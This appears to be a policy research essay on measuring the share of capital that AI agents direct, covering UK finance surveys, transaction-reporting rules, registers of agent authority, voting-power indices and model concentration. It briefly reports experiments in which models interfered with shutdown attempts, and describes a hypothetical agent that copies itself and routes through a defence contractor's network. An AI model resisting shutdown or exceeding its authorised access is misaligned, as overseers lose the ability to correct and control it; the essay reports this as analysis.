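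The 2026 survey, published in October, asked about AI agents. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed some, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The survey distinguished four grades of autonomy, and a firm could report several:

| Grade of autonomy | Firms using it | Would it give an agent a control right over capital? |
|---|---|---|
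| Supports people's decisions | 80% | No, if people consider the advice |
| Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% | No, if the rules leave nothing open |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | Possibly, over the actions that need no approval |
| Broad autonomy, with limited human involvement in real time | 2% | Yes, if the actions direct capital |

The final condition matters because the most common agents were for office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms (about nine) expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the next year.

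Both surveys report 2% for the highest grade, but the 2024 figure is a share of use cases and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the match doesn't mean that autonomy stayed the same. Neither figure measures the share of money involved. A bank that approves a million loans with one scoring model might report a single use case, and an ordinary scoring model may not count as an agent. The 2024 survey came closer to measuring money by asking firms to rate how material each use was, which could reflect its financial value or the number of customers affected. Firms rated 16% of uses as highly material.

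By 2026, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of the highly material ones. SCHUFA's arrangement, in which one company builds the model and another lends the money, may therefore be common among highly material systems.

### A scorecard with a fixed cut-off

Suppose a lender gives applicants points for steady work, low debts and a clean payment history, and lends $10,000 to everyone with at least 600 points. Of 10,000 applicants, 7,000 qualify, so the lender commits $70 million. An applicant with 590 points gets an automatic refusal that no employee sees.

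This is almost certainly an automated decision under Article 22, but under the working definition of a control right the scorecard controls nothing, because its points and cut-off leave no room for choice. The answers differ because Article 22 protects applicants from decisions in which nobody considered their case, whereas a measure of AI control is meant to identify choices that no person made. Here the lender's managers made the choice in advance. If they raise the cut-off to 620 and only 6,500 applicants qualify, they have withheld $5 million with one decision.

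The answer is less obvious if the lender replaces the scorecard with a machine-learning model trained on two million past loans. Suppose the managers set the new cut-off so that 7,000 applicants still qualify, but 800 of them would have been refused under the scorecard. The managers have decided how many loans to make, but the model's scores determine who gets them.

The model has some discretion over which borrowers get loans, but not over the size, price or number of loans. One can argue that nothing important has changed, because the model always gives the same answer for the same file and the managers tested it before they adopted it. But testing average losses doesn't amount to choosing those 800 people, and several competent officers with the lender's policy and the same files would probably not have picked the same ones. The model's authority to select borrowers covers the whole $70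 million. The $8 million that went to different people measures its influence compared with the old scorecard.

### An agent with $20 million to lend

According to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent negotiate and approve loans to small businesses, up to $250,000 each and $20 million in total. The agent may charge between 7% and 12% interest, and expected losses must stay below 3%. It might offer a restaurant 9% with the kitchen equipment as collateral or 10.5% without, then accept a counter-offer. No employee reviews the individual loans.

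This agent holds a control right because it chooses the borrowers, amounts, prices and terms within its limits. It could lend all $20 million to restaurants in one city unless the bank also capped lending to each industry. Many of its decisions would still fall outside Article 22, which protects individuals but not companies.

The amount the agent controls changes as it lends. Once it has lent $14 million of its $20 million limit, it can commit only $6 million more, and the borrowers decide how to use the $14 million within the terms of their loans. The agent keeps some control over that money only if it can postpone payments, release collateral or demand early repayment after a default, rather than leaving all of this to the bank's staff. When borrowers repay $4 million, the agent can lend it again only if the limit applies to loans outstanding rather than to the total it may ever lend.

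The borrower may have an agent too. Technology companies whose systems can arrange borrowing for consumers could fall within UK financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). If a household's agent negotiated with the bank's, the bank's agent would decide whether to lend, and the household's agent would decide what debt to take on.

The bank can revoke its agent's authority immediately and so stop new loans, but the $14 million already lent will stay with the borrowers the agent chose, on the terms it agreed, until they repay or default.

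## Recording the authority that AI systems hold

Investment firms in the EU and the UK already have to tell their regulator which person or algorithm within the firm decided to buy or sell. They do this in the transaction report they send after most trades in listed shares, bonds and related instruments. The EU requirement is in Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2017/590, a technical standard usually called RTS 22. The UK kept the rule when it left the EU, and its text is in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. A separate entry in the report identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to execute the trade, for instance by choosing the exchange.

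According to the preamble to *RTS 22* (2016), the rule exists because people or algorithms that make investment decisions may be responsible for market abuse.

### One code for each algorithm

When an algorithm is responsible for the decision, the firm enters a code for it in field 57 of the transaction report. The code must meet three conditions:

- It is unique to each "set of code or trading strategy", whatever the algorithm trades and wherever it trades.
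- The firm uses it consistently for the same algorithm or version.
- The firm never reuses it for a different algorithm.

An investigator who notices suspicious trades can therefore find every other trade that the firm attributed to the same algorithm. But each firm assigns its own codes, so if twelve fund managers use the same model, an investigator can't tell from the codes. A firm could also argue that an updated model doesn't need a new code because its trading strategy hasn't changed. The codes might then stay the same even after an update that made the firm's agents sell $30 million of shares.

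Firms complete field 57 only when they trade for themselves or for a client who has given them a discretionary mandate. If a household connects its own AI agent to a brokerage account, the broker treats the household as the decision-maker and leaves the field empty.

Article 8 requires a firm to set criteria in advance for choosing the person with primary responsibility when several people share a decision, but it does not cover the many decisions that people share with an algorithm. The FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), whose rules take effect on 3 April 2028, does cover them. Firms may still set their own criteria, but the FCA expects the named person to have "a level of practical involvement" in the decisions, which may rule out senior managers who rarely look at individual trades.

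This guidance would stop a firm from naming a director who never sees the trades, but not an employee who approves 400 a day without reading them, since giving those approvals is arguably practical involvement. The report also has room for only one name or code, so the firm must attribute the decision entirely to the employee or entirely to the algorithm.

| How the decision is made | What the firm enters in field 57 |
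|---|---|
| A fixed formula picks shares for a client with a discretionary mandate | The formula's code |
| An AI agent picks shares for the same client, with only a broad goal | The agent's code |
| An AI agent proposes trades and an employee approves them unread | Probably the employee |
| A household's own AI agent places an order through a broker | Nothing |

The first two entries look alike, although the formula allows no discretion and the agent decides almost everything. Measuring AI control by counting trades with algorithm codes would therefore wrongly include index programs and miss trades that people only appear to approve.

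### When another firm supplied the algorithm

Many firms will use an AI model that another company built. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, has addressed a similar case for execution algorithms. According to ESMA (2020), a firm that uses another firm's execution algorithm must report whichever of its own staff or algorithms was primarily responsible for using it, and must not enter a code for the supplier's algorithm. The supplier enters that code in its own report, but only if it is an investment firm with a duty to report.

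AI developers usually aren't investment firms. If the same approach applies to investment decisions, which ESMA's answer does not address, no transaction report would identify the developer's model. A regulator could see that a firm's algorithm "A17" bought shares but would have to ask the firm which model the algorithm used. Knowing who supplied the model is more useful for finding out how much money depends on one developer than for tracing a single suspicious trade.

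### What current reforms keep

The EU and the UK are both simplifying transaction reports, and both have so far kept the entries on algorithms. ESMA decided in its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) not to amend the standard until it had reviewed financial reporting as a whole. Its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026), the outcome of that review, lists optional entries that national regulators should stop treating as a priority. The list does not include the entries on who made and executed a decision.

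ESMA also recommends replacing several overlapping reports with a single one. In its optimistic scenario, EU legislators would agree on the necessary changes by mid-2028 and ESMA would finish the new template by mid-2029. ESMA has not yet chosen the data that the template will require, so the entries on algorithms could still change.

The UK is further along. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts the number of entries in a report from 65 to 52 but keeps those for investment and execution decisions, renumbered 51 and 52. Exchanges and other trading venues report trades for firms that have no reporting duty of their own, many of them foreign. The FCA found that having to collect personal details of the people behind each trade may discourage these firms from trading in the UK. From 2028, the venue can enter a code showing that a person made the decision, without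 naming anyone. If an algorithm made the decision, the venue must still identify it.

### Records made before and after the event

Payment mandates and funds' published votes fill some of the gaps in transaction reports and leave others open:

| Record | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction report | Each trade, and the person or algorithm the firm considers responsible | The algorithm's limits, and whether anyone reviewed its choice |
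| Signed payment mandate | The limits a user approved, and the agent's signature on each purchase | Instructions that nobody has turned into checkable rules |
| Published fund votes | How the fund voted on each proposal | Who or what recommended the vote, and whether anyone changed it |

A mandate comes closest to a record of authority, because it exists before the agent acts. Transaction reports and votes appear only after a decision, and they don't capture every decision. Suppose an AI agent with authority over a $100 million portfolio studies it every day for a year and decides each time to keep everything. The agent has directed the whole $100 million, but there are no trades to report.

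A mandate doesn't show how the agent or its user behaved. If a user signs a mandate with a $500 monthly limit and then cancels half of the agent's orders, the agent has less real authority than the mandate grants. A useful register would have to combine the terms of each agent's authority with evidence of how people supervise the agent.

### How many agents are there?

A register also has to identify the agents, which is harder than identifying people. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheaper models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can say which one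 chose that route.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to a responsible human. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that did the harm. They argue that thick identity is necessary because people can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do, and a penalty has no effect if it falls on the wrong agent.

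Several features of AI systems make such units hard to find:

- One agent can split into many copies that work at the same time.
- Models from different companies can work together on one task.
- An agent's model, instructions and memory can change piece by piece until nothing of the original is left.
- Some copies last for minutes and others for years.
- A copy may inherit all of the original's memory, part of it or none.
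- Outsiders can observe what two copies do, but can't reliably tell whether they have the same goals.

There is a little evidence that the boundaries affect behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. These models may be influenced by whether other copies survive, but that doesn't establish where one agent ends and another begins.

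A register of capital can avoid most of this problem by counting money instead of agents. If an agent with authority over $300,000 makes seventeen copies that can all trade the same account, AI systems still direct only $300,000. Thin identity is enough to connect that amount to an owner and a deployer. The register also needs the model's name and version, since an update can change how the money is invested.

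### Companies as identifiers

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both identity problems with an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a company that acts through a secret cryptographic key. People would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI systems would run it. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Like the shareholders of an ordinary company, its owners would normally risk only what they had put into it.

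The owner would give the key to a managing AI system, which could issue tokens with narrower powers to other systems. In the internet example, one copy might receive a token to inspect the network's settings but not change them, and another a token to spend up to $100. A bank that received a payment order would check the token and its limits, without needing to identify which copy had sent it. If something went wrong, investigators could follow the tokens back to the main key, the A-corp and its owners.

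This would work well as thin identity, and the technology it needs is already in everyday use. The claim about thick identity is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues reason that every AI system needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so a managing system will share control only with systems that have the same goals. They expect A-corps that chose badly to waste their resources and fail, and the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent aims. This resembles the argument that competition eliminates badly run firms, but competition often works slowly, and an A-corp with a rich owner could survive for years while its AI systems worked against one another.

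Other proposals attach the identifier to the AI system itself. Arbel and colleagues cite the scheme in *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and others, as one that could provide thin but not thick identity. The agent's public key in an Agent Payments Protocol mandate is a narrower identifier of this kind. Existing identifiers would mostly be enough for the people and firms in a register. Companies that trade in financial markets already have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code, and UK firms may not carry out a reportable trade for a client company without its code.

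### A minimum entry

Suppose an invented furniture maker, Alder, has $40 million in cash. It lets an AI agent place $30 million of this in bank deposits and money market funds, which hold safe short-term debt, and tells the agent to earn as much interest as it can while keeping enough money within reach to pay the bills. The other $10 million must stay in Alder's current account. An entry for the agent needs at least eleven items:

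| Item | Alder's entry | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Alder | The bank |
| Deployer | Alder's treasury department, with software from an outside supplier | The supplier |
| Agent and model version | Cash agent 1, on version 4.1 of the supplier's model since 3 November | The supplier |
| Assets covered | $30 million of the $40 million | Alder's written instructions |
| Power held | Placing cash with twelve approved banks and funds, up to $5 million in each | Alder's written instructions |
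| Decision stage | Proposes and carries out every transfer, and ratifies those that need no approval | The activity log |
| Cap | $4 million a day without approval | The bank, if it enforces the cap |
| Approval rule | The treasurer must approve any transfer above $2 million | The bank, if it enforces the rule |
| Time to reverse | One working day for the funds, up to three months for fixed deposits | The banks and funds |
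| Who can revoke | The treasurer or finance director, without notice | The bank |
| Observed override rate | 2 of the 40 transfers that the treasurer reviewed last quarter | The activity log |

The cap and the approval rule have to appear together, because the agent could otherwise avoid approval by splitting a large transfer. Even with both, it could rearrange all $30 million in eight working days without asking anyone, if none of it is in fixed deposits.

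If the agent's login reaches the whole $40 million, Alder should add a note of this next to the authorised $30 million.

The override rate is easy to misread because it depends on which transfers are counted. The treasurer changed or rejected two transfers, which is 5% of the 40 reviewed but only 1% of the 200 the agent made that quarter. Neither figure shows whether the treasurer read the other 38 proposals, so Alder should also record the results of any test with planted errors, such as four caught out of ten.

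If the agent may also decide when to pay suppliers' invoices, Alder needs a second entry, because that power applies to different money and is limited to the timing of payments.

### When an agent delegates

Agents can pass their authority on, which could make a register unmanageable. Alder's agent might create one sub-agent to deal with banks and another to deal with funds, and let each use up to $20 million. Adding their limits gives $40 million, but the agent may place only $30 million. The register can avoid this by applying the ordinary rule that nobody can delegate more authority than they have. The sub-agents' limits belong under the agent's entry, and the total stays at $30 million.

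Short-lived sub-agents don't need their own entries, because a log of the tokens they received, like the one an A-corp would keep, would let an investigator reconstruct what each was allowed to do. Authority that leaves the company does need a separate entry. If Alder's agent gives $5 million to an investment platform whose own AI agent chooses the funds, the new entry should name the platform as deployer, and Alder's entry should fall to $25 million, with a note of the transfer. Otherwise, both entries would count the same $5 million.

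### Who would pay for it

The FCA estimates that UK transaction reporting costs firms £493 million a year, and says its new rules should reduce this to about £385 million. Regulators who have just promised firms these savings will not be keen to add the cost of a register of AI systems' authority.

A register would need one entry for each authority, not one for each trade. Alder would update its entry when it changed a limit or the supplier changed the model, and would report the override rate, perhaps every quarter. Much of the cost would come from keeping logs of what people approved, changed and rejected. A company that lets software move $30 million should arguably keep such logs anyway, but a household with $3,000 in a trading app shouldn't have to.

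EU rules on derivatives suggest a way to spare small users the work of filing. Companies outside finance make up about 55% of those who must report under these and similar rules, but account for less than 10% of the trades. ESMA recommends that when such a company trades with a financial firm, the financial firm report for both. A bank or broker could file the entries for its small customers, since it knows the account, the balance and any limits it enforces. It wouldn't know what a customer had told the agent in private, so these entries would be rougher than Alder's.

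### What to keep private

A public register would be useful to thieves. Anyone who read Alder's entry would know which login reaches the current account and that a transfer of $1.9 million needs no human approval. Competitors could learn how a fund divides its money between strategies. The entries should therefore go to a regulator in confidence, as transaction reports do, and the regulator could publish totals for each kind of asset and power. It would have to combine categories that contained only one or two large firms.

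Employees' names are mostly unnecessary. An entry can give the reviewer's role, such as treasurer, and the company can keep the name on file for an investigation. The FCA accepted a similar compromise when it decided to let trading venues leave out people's names but not algorithms' codes.

### Reporting too little authority

Companies would often have reasons to understate what their AI systems control. Reporting extensive control might alarm customers, attract a regulator's attention or weaken a claim that a person was in charge when something went wrong. The simplest way to understate it is to name an employee as the decision maker and add an approval button. A company could also describe an AI agent as a program that follows fixed rules, or divide a large authority into several that each fall below a reporting threshold. Hedge funds have used 61-day notice periods to avoid a 60-day rule,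 which suggests that some firms would quickly look for such methods.

A fund that advertises its advanced AI may instead want to report more AI control than it has, so a regulator can't assume that every error makes the total too low.

Comparing records from different sources is the best protection against both. If Alder reported that the treasurer approves every transfer but the bank's records showed hundreds of transfers at night with no approval, either the report or the records would be wrong. Similarly, if a firm claimed to have no software with discretion but most of its transaction reports contained algorithm codes, it would have to show that fixed rules produced those trades. ESMA decided against letting only one party report each derivatives trade because authorities would lose the independent data they use to check for errors and gaps. Having banks file for small customers would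 save money but give up some of this protection.

The rules could also discourage vague answers. If a company says that people review its agent's decisions but can't produce a log or test results, the register could count the full amount as under AI direction and mark the figure as unverified. This would sometimes overstate the AI system's control, but the company could correct the entry by supplying evidence. Banks could also refuse to give an agent access to a large account until its owner had filed an entry, much as UK firms must wait for a client's identifier before trading.

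None of this helps if the bank doesn't know that an agent is using the account. If a customer gives an agent their own password, the agent may look to the bank like a customer who logs in often and pays bills overnight. The customer would probably never have filed an entry, and the bank would have no record to compare with one.

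## Adding the records into one measure

A regulator that had an entry like Alder's for every AI agent could add up the authorised amounts and divide by the value of the capital that people own. It would have to do this separately for each kind of power, because one agent may trade an asset while another votes it. For a power k, such as disposal or voting, the share of human-owned capital under AI direction is

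D_k = Σ V_i a_ik / Σ V_i

where V_i is the value of asset i and a_ik is the authority that AI systems have over it, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The sums cover every human-owned asset to which the power applies. Suppose a household has two portfolios, worth $300,000 and $700,000. If AI systems have complete trading authority over the first and half of the authority over the second, they direct $650,000 of the $1 million, or 65%.

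Because the AI systems own nothing, D_k is also the AI-direction wedge for that power, measured as a difference. The ratio form remains undefined.

The formula weights each asset by its value because a simple count can misrepresent how much capital agents control. *Corporate Control Around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2019) found that governments controlled 4.8% of 26,843 listed companies in 2012, but those companies made up 13.8% of total market value. Similarly, a thousand household agents that direct $3,000 each together direct a tenth as much money as one corporate agent with $30 million.

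### Turning authority into a number

Markets and accounts supply the values in the formula, but someone has to judge the authority. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, had a similar problem when they measured who controls 43,060 transnational corporations. They could observe who owned the shares, but they could only estimate control, and they used three different rules to do it. Suppose one shareholder has 20% of a company and eight others have 10% each:

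- The linear rule treats control as equal to ownership, so the largest shareholder has 20% of the control.
- The threshold rule gives complete control to anyone with more than half of the shares and none to the others, so the largest shareholder has 0%.
- The relative rule squares each holding and divides it by the sum of the squares, so the largest shareholder has 33%.

The choice of rule made little difference to their main result, that control is extremely concentrated. Under the threshold rule, 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the value of all these corporations. For AI systems, the choice can change the result completely.

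### An example with 100 units of capital

Suppose people own capital worth 100 units, divided as follows:

- 40 units are in an index fund. A fixed rule picks the shares, and the fund's managers follow an AI system's voting advice 95% of the time.
- 30 units are in shares that an AI agent trades without prior approval. The owners vote these shares themselves.
- 20 units are in business loans. Loan officers make the decisions and follow an AI system's recommendations 95% of the time.
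- 10 units are in cash, of which an agent may spend 1 unit a month without asking.

How much of this capital do AI systems direct? The answer depends on what counts:

| What counts as AI direction | Index fund (40) | Traded shares (30) | Loans (20) | Cash (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rights that nobody can revoke | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action without prior approval | 0 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 31 |
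| The same, plus loan decisions that followed the AI system | 0 | 30 | 19 | 1 | 50 |
| The same, but only loan decisions that the AI system changed (15%) | 0 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 34 |
| All followed decisions, including votes | 38 | 30 | 19 | 1 | 88 |

The total is 0 because the definition of control is strict and excludes authority that an owner can withdraw. The total would still be 0 if AI agents traded every share in the world under contracts that the shares' owners could cancel.

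The total of 31 is the easiest to check, because a bank or broker can see from an account's settings whether an agent needs approval. It is probably too low if loan officers approve recommendations without reading them.

The total of 50 assumes that the officers defer to the AI system when they agree with it. But officers who study every file might also agree with it 95% of the time, so agreement alone doesn't show influence. If the system changed the outcome in only 15% of cases, it influenced 3 units of lending and the total is 34. A test with planted errors could estimate the system's authority instead. If the officers caught 60% of the errors, its authority would be about 0.4, or 8 units of loans, and the total would be 39.

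The total of 88 is wrong because it adds the power to vote shares to the power to dispose of assets. If AI systems both traded and voted 100 units of shares, this method would count 200 units under AI direction. The 38 units of followed votes belong in a separate calculation of voting power. Only the index fund and the traded shares carry votes, and together they total 70 units, so AI systems direct up to 38 of 70 units, or 54%.

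### What people still direct

AI systems dispose of 50 of the 100 units. A fixed rule decides what the index fund buys and sells, which accounts for another 40. People make current decisions about only the remaining 10: the 9 units of cash beyond the agent's budget, and the 1 unit of loans on which the officers rejected the AI system's recommendation.

Counting the index fund's 40 units under fixed rules, separately from human direction, shows whether an AI agent has replaced a rule or human decision-makers. Suppose the index fund hands 20 units to an AI agent that picks shares. AI direction rises from 50 to 70 and human direction stays the same, because the agent has replaced a rule. If the agent had instead taken over 20 units from human fund managers, AI direction would have risen by the same amount, but human direction would have fallen by 20. One could also credit the 40 units to people,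 since they chose the index rule and can replace it. That would fairly describe who is responsible for the rule, but both changes would then appear as a shift of 20 units from people to AI.

### Stocks and flows

The agent that may spend 1 unit a month can spend 12 units in a year, more than the 10 in the account, because new income refills it. The table should still record 1 rather than 12, because the value of capital is a stock, an amount that exists at one moment, while spending is a flow, an amount over a period. If flows counted, an agent that bought and sold the 30 units of shares it controls four times a year would be counted as directing 120 units, more than the people own.

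Spending should be totaled separately. If the owners spend a total of 48 units a year, the agent directs up to 25% of their spending. If nobody reviews the purchases, this figure is close to the scale of unsupervised AI spending that Kulveit and colleagues want to track. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) similarly separates the number of industrial robots in operation from the number that companies install each year, and calculates the ratio of the two.

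Loans mix stocks and flows in a less obvious way. The AI system's recommendations helped to choose the borrowers of the 20 units, but the borrowers now have the money. If they repay a quarter of it each year, the bank has 5 units a year to lend again, and the AI system would guide 4.75 of those. The 19 units in the table therefore show who decided where existing capital went. A measure of who can move capital today would include only money that is ready to lend, which might be less than 1 unit on any given day. Either measure is defensible, but anyone publishing a figure should state which one it is.

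The measure can also change because of prices, without any change in authority. If the shares that the agent trades double in price and nothing else changes, the share of capital that AI systems direct without prior approval rises from 31% to 47% (61 of 130 units). To account for this, statisticians could also publish the figure at the previous year's prices.

### Counting the same money twice

The price of a company's shares reflects the cash it holds. Suppose the 30 units of traded shares include 2 units for cash in the companies' bank accounts, and AI agents like Alder's manage that cash. A regulator that added the companies' entries to the shareholders' would count the cash twice and get 33 units instead of 31.

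Both kinds of agent have power, since the trading agent decides who owns the shares and the companies' agents decide which bank holds the cash. The simplest solution is to measure one level at a time. A measure for households would include their shares, funds and deposits but leave out everything the companies own. A measure for companies would include their cash, buildings and machines but leave out the shares.

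The problem is worse when companies own one another. Vitali and colleagues found that the existing way of adding up direct and indirect control then severely overestimates the total. If two companies are worth 100 units each and each owns half of the other, the uncorrected sum under the linear rule gives each company control over 100 units, because it keeps adding value as it follows the ownership links around the circle. The correction ignores any link that leads back to the company in question, which reduces the figure to 50, half of the other company's value. A measure of AI direction would need the same correction if AI agents ran funds that invested in one another.

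### Votes that matter only near a majority

The formula treats every vote as equally powerful, so it counts AI systems as having twice as much voting power when they direct twice as many shares. In an actual ballot, votes have power only when they change the result. A shareholder with 49% of the votes may decide nothing, although two more percentage points would let it decide everything.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which two game theorists proposed in 1954, takes this into account. Imagine that shareholders join the "yes" side one at a time in random order. The shareholder who brings the total past half is pivotal, and each shareholder's index is the proportion of all possible orders in which that shareholder is pivotal. Suppose one AI system directs 40 of a company's 100 votes and 51 votes are enough to win:

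| Who has the other 60 votes | AI system's share of votes | AI system's Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| One shareholder with 51 and another with 9 | 40% | 0% |
| Two shareholders with 30 each | 40% | 33% |
| Sixty shareholders with one each | 40% | 66% |

In the first case, the AI system never matters, because the largest shareholder wins without it. In the second, any two of the three voters can win together, so all three have equal power even though they hold different numbers of votes. In the third, no opponent has more than one vote, and the system's share of the power is much larger than its 40% share of the votes.

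Real companies vary in the same way. Aminadav and Papaioannou report that, by most accounts, an investor with 16.4% of the votes controlled the French retailer Carrefour. At the Russian gas producer Novatek, the largest shareholder had about 28% but could not control the company alone, because three others held roughly 23%, 16% and 9%.

A measure covering thousands of companies might not need the index for all of them. Aminadav and Papaioannou compared the index with the simple rule that anyone with more than 20% of the votes has control, and both classified 90.4% of companies the same way. The results differed mostly for companies where no shareholder had 20% but one still dominated the other, scattered shareholders. AI systems that direct votes for many funds could easily be in that position.

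The index has limits too. It assumes that every order is equally likely, which is unrealistic if some shareholders usually vote together. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) note in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, a review of ways to measure control, that different power indices can give the same shareholder quite different scores. It would therefore be sensible to publish the plain share of votes, with a separate list of the companies where AI-directed votes could change the result.

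That list would also depend on how many AI systems there are. If a company had 100 shareholders with one vote each, and forty of them were funds that each followed a different, unrelated system, the systems' indices would add up to 40%. If all forty funds followed the same system, its index would be 66%. These figures measure power over the outcome, whether or not the funds legally form a group under Section 13(d).

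### Ten funds that share two models

The wedge does not measure how many separate systems make the decisions. If ten funds let AI agents trade all of the funds' capital, D_k for disposal is 100% whether the agents use ten models or one.

Competition authorities measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's market share. In an example from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market give an index of 2,600. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. US authorities generally regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

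For the ten funds, the index by fund is 1,000 (ten times 10 squared), regardless of which models they use. The index by model is also 1,000 if each fund has its own model, but it is 5,000 (twice 50 squared) if five funds use one model and five use another. The authorities chose the 1,800 threshold for mergers, so it has no special meaning here, but the difference between 1,000 and 5,000 is still large.

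Two funds with the same model won't always make the same choice, because they may have different instructions and data. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026), a study of farmers who rely on shared software, uses a formula that allows for this. The fertilizer study combines the HHI, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the correlation ρ between the errors of users who share a model:

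effective concentration = ρ × HHI + (1 − ρ) / n

where n is the number of users. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of fully independent users that would be equally concentrated. With ten funds and a correlation of 0.7, the results are:

| Models that the ten funds use | HHI by fund | HHI by model | Equivalent number of independent funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, one for each fund | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
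| Two, with five funds each | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.6 |
| One | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.4 |

The correlation of 0.7 comes from an experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of a language model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using forty copies instead of ten made almost no difference.

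The first row of the table is based on the assumption that different models make unrelated errors, which is too optimistic. In the same study, the errors of models from different developers also had a correlation of about 0.4, so ten different models would be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters. The study tested small models on questions about common misconceptions, which may have made their errors more correlated than they would be in finance. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions. Some of that similarity may come from answers the models had seen in training.

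Counting developers instead of models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each model's trades that was not explained by the gap between price and true value. More capable models traded more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. The study had only 21 pairs of models, so it could easily have missed a modest developer effect.

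How similar two models look also depends on how similar the researcher expects independent models to be. Two students who both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong haven't necessarily copied from each other. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared. But this adjustment can hide real similarity, because an error that all the models share looks like a hard question. A regulator could therefore publish the HHI by model as a fact and the equivalent number of independent funds as an estimate, along with the assumptions behind it.

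The public data are still far from either. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, the Bank of England found that the three most common outside suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers firms reported. That figure counts how often firms named a supplier, so it does not show how much money depends on each one.

### One headline number or a table

A single number is easy for journalists and legislators to remember and easy to follow from year to year. It also prevents a company or a government from quoting whichever row of a table looks best. Means's figure for the companies under management control had the same appeal.

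The main difficulty in producing a single number is deciding how much each power counts relative to the others. If voting a share counts for a tenth as much as being able to sell it, the 38 units of followed votes add 3.8 to the 50 units of disposal power. If it counts for half as much, they add 19. There is no obvious reason to prefer either weight, and the right one would change with every takeover bid.

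A total can also stay the same while the holdings that make it up change. Suppose the bank in the example returns all loan decisions to its officers, and the index fund gives 19 units to an AI agent to trade. The total is still 50, but borrowers now deal with people and a new agent is active in the stock market. Abeltino and colleagues make the same point about trade, where a country's total may hardly change as it comes to depend on one partner instead of two. Gondauri and Batiashvili reported their indicators of AI and robotics separately because a single index could hide the differences between them.

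A table for the 100 units would need only a few rows:

| Power | Total it applies to | AI systems | People | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposal, if only action without prior approval counts | 100 units | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Disposal, if followed loan advice also counts | 100 units | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Voting, if only votes without prior approval count | 70 units | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Voting, if followed advice also counts | 70 units | 54% | 46% | 0% |
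| Spending over a year, without prior approval | 48 units | 25% | 75% | 0% |

The two rows for disposal give a lower and an upper figure, as do the two for voting. The gap between each pair of figures shows how much the measure depends on whether people examine the advice they follow. Testing whether people catch errors planted in that advice would narrow the gap. The range for voting is currently 0% to 54%, which means nobody knows who directs these votes.

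The table is better for anyone who has to act on the results. If the public needs a headline figure, the best one is the 31% in the first row, because it concerns one power and requires no assumptions about what reviewers were thinking. It should come with a warning that it leaves out approvals that nobody reads. No country could yet fill in such a table. Gondauri and Batiashvili, who use public data on AI adoption and investment, say their article does not directly measure how much people have fully delegated to agents.

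### A large wedge may be harmless

One objection is that the size of the wedge doesn't matter if AI agents do what their owners want. A household loses nothing, and saves a good deal of time, if its agent buys exactly the shares the household would have bought. On this view, only the agent's faithfulness matters, and a measure that gives a faithful agent and a treacherous one the same score leaves it out.

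The wedge measures who directs capital, not how well the owners are served, so a high figure is not evidence of harm.

The simulations by Ross and colleagues show why the two questions need separate answers. The researchers let language models trade a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random, and gradually raised the models' share of the market. When the models had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as that share grew. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which said the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. The share of trading under AI direction was 100% in both all-AI markets, even though prices were accurate in one and far from the true value in the other.

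Like the wedge, concentration does not measure harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind is not always worse than using many. In the study of farmers, it can even be best for everyone to use the same model if it is accurate enough.

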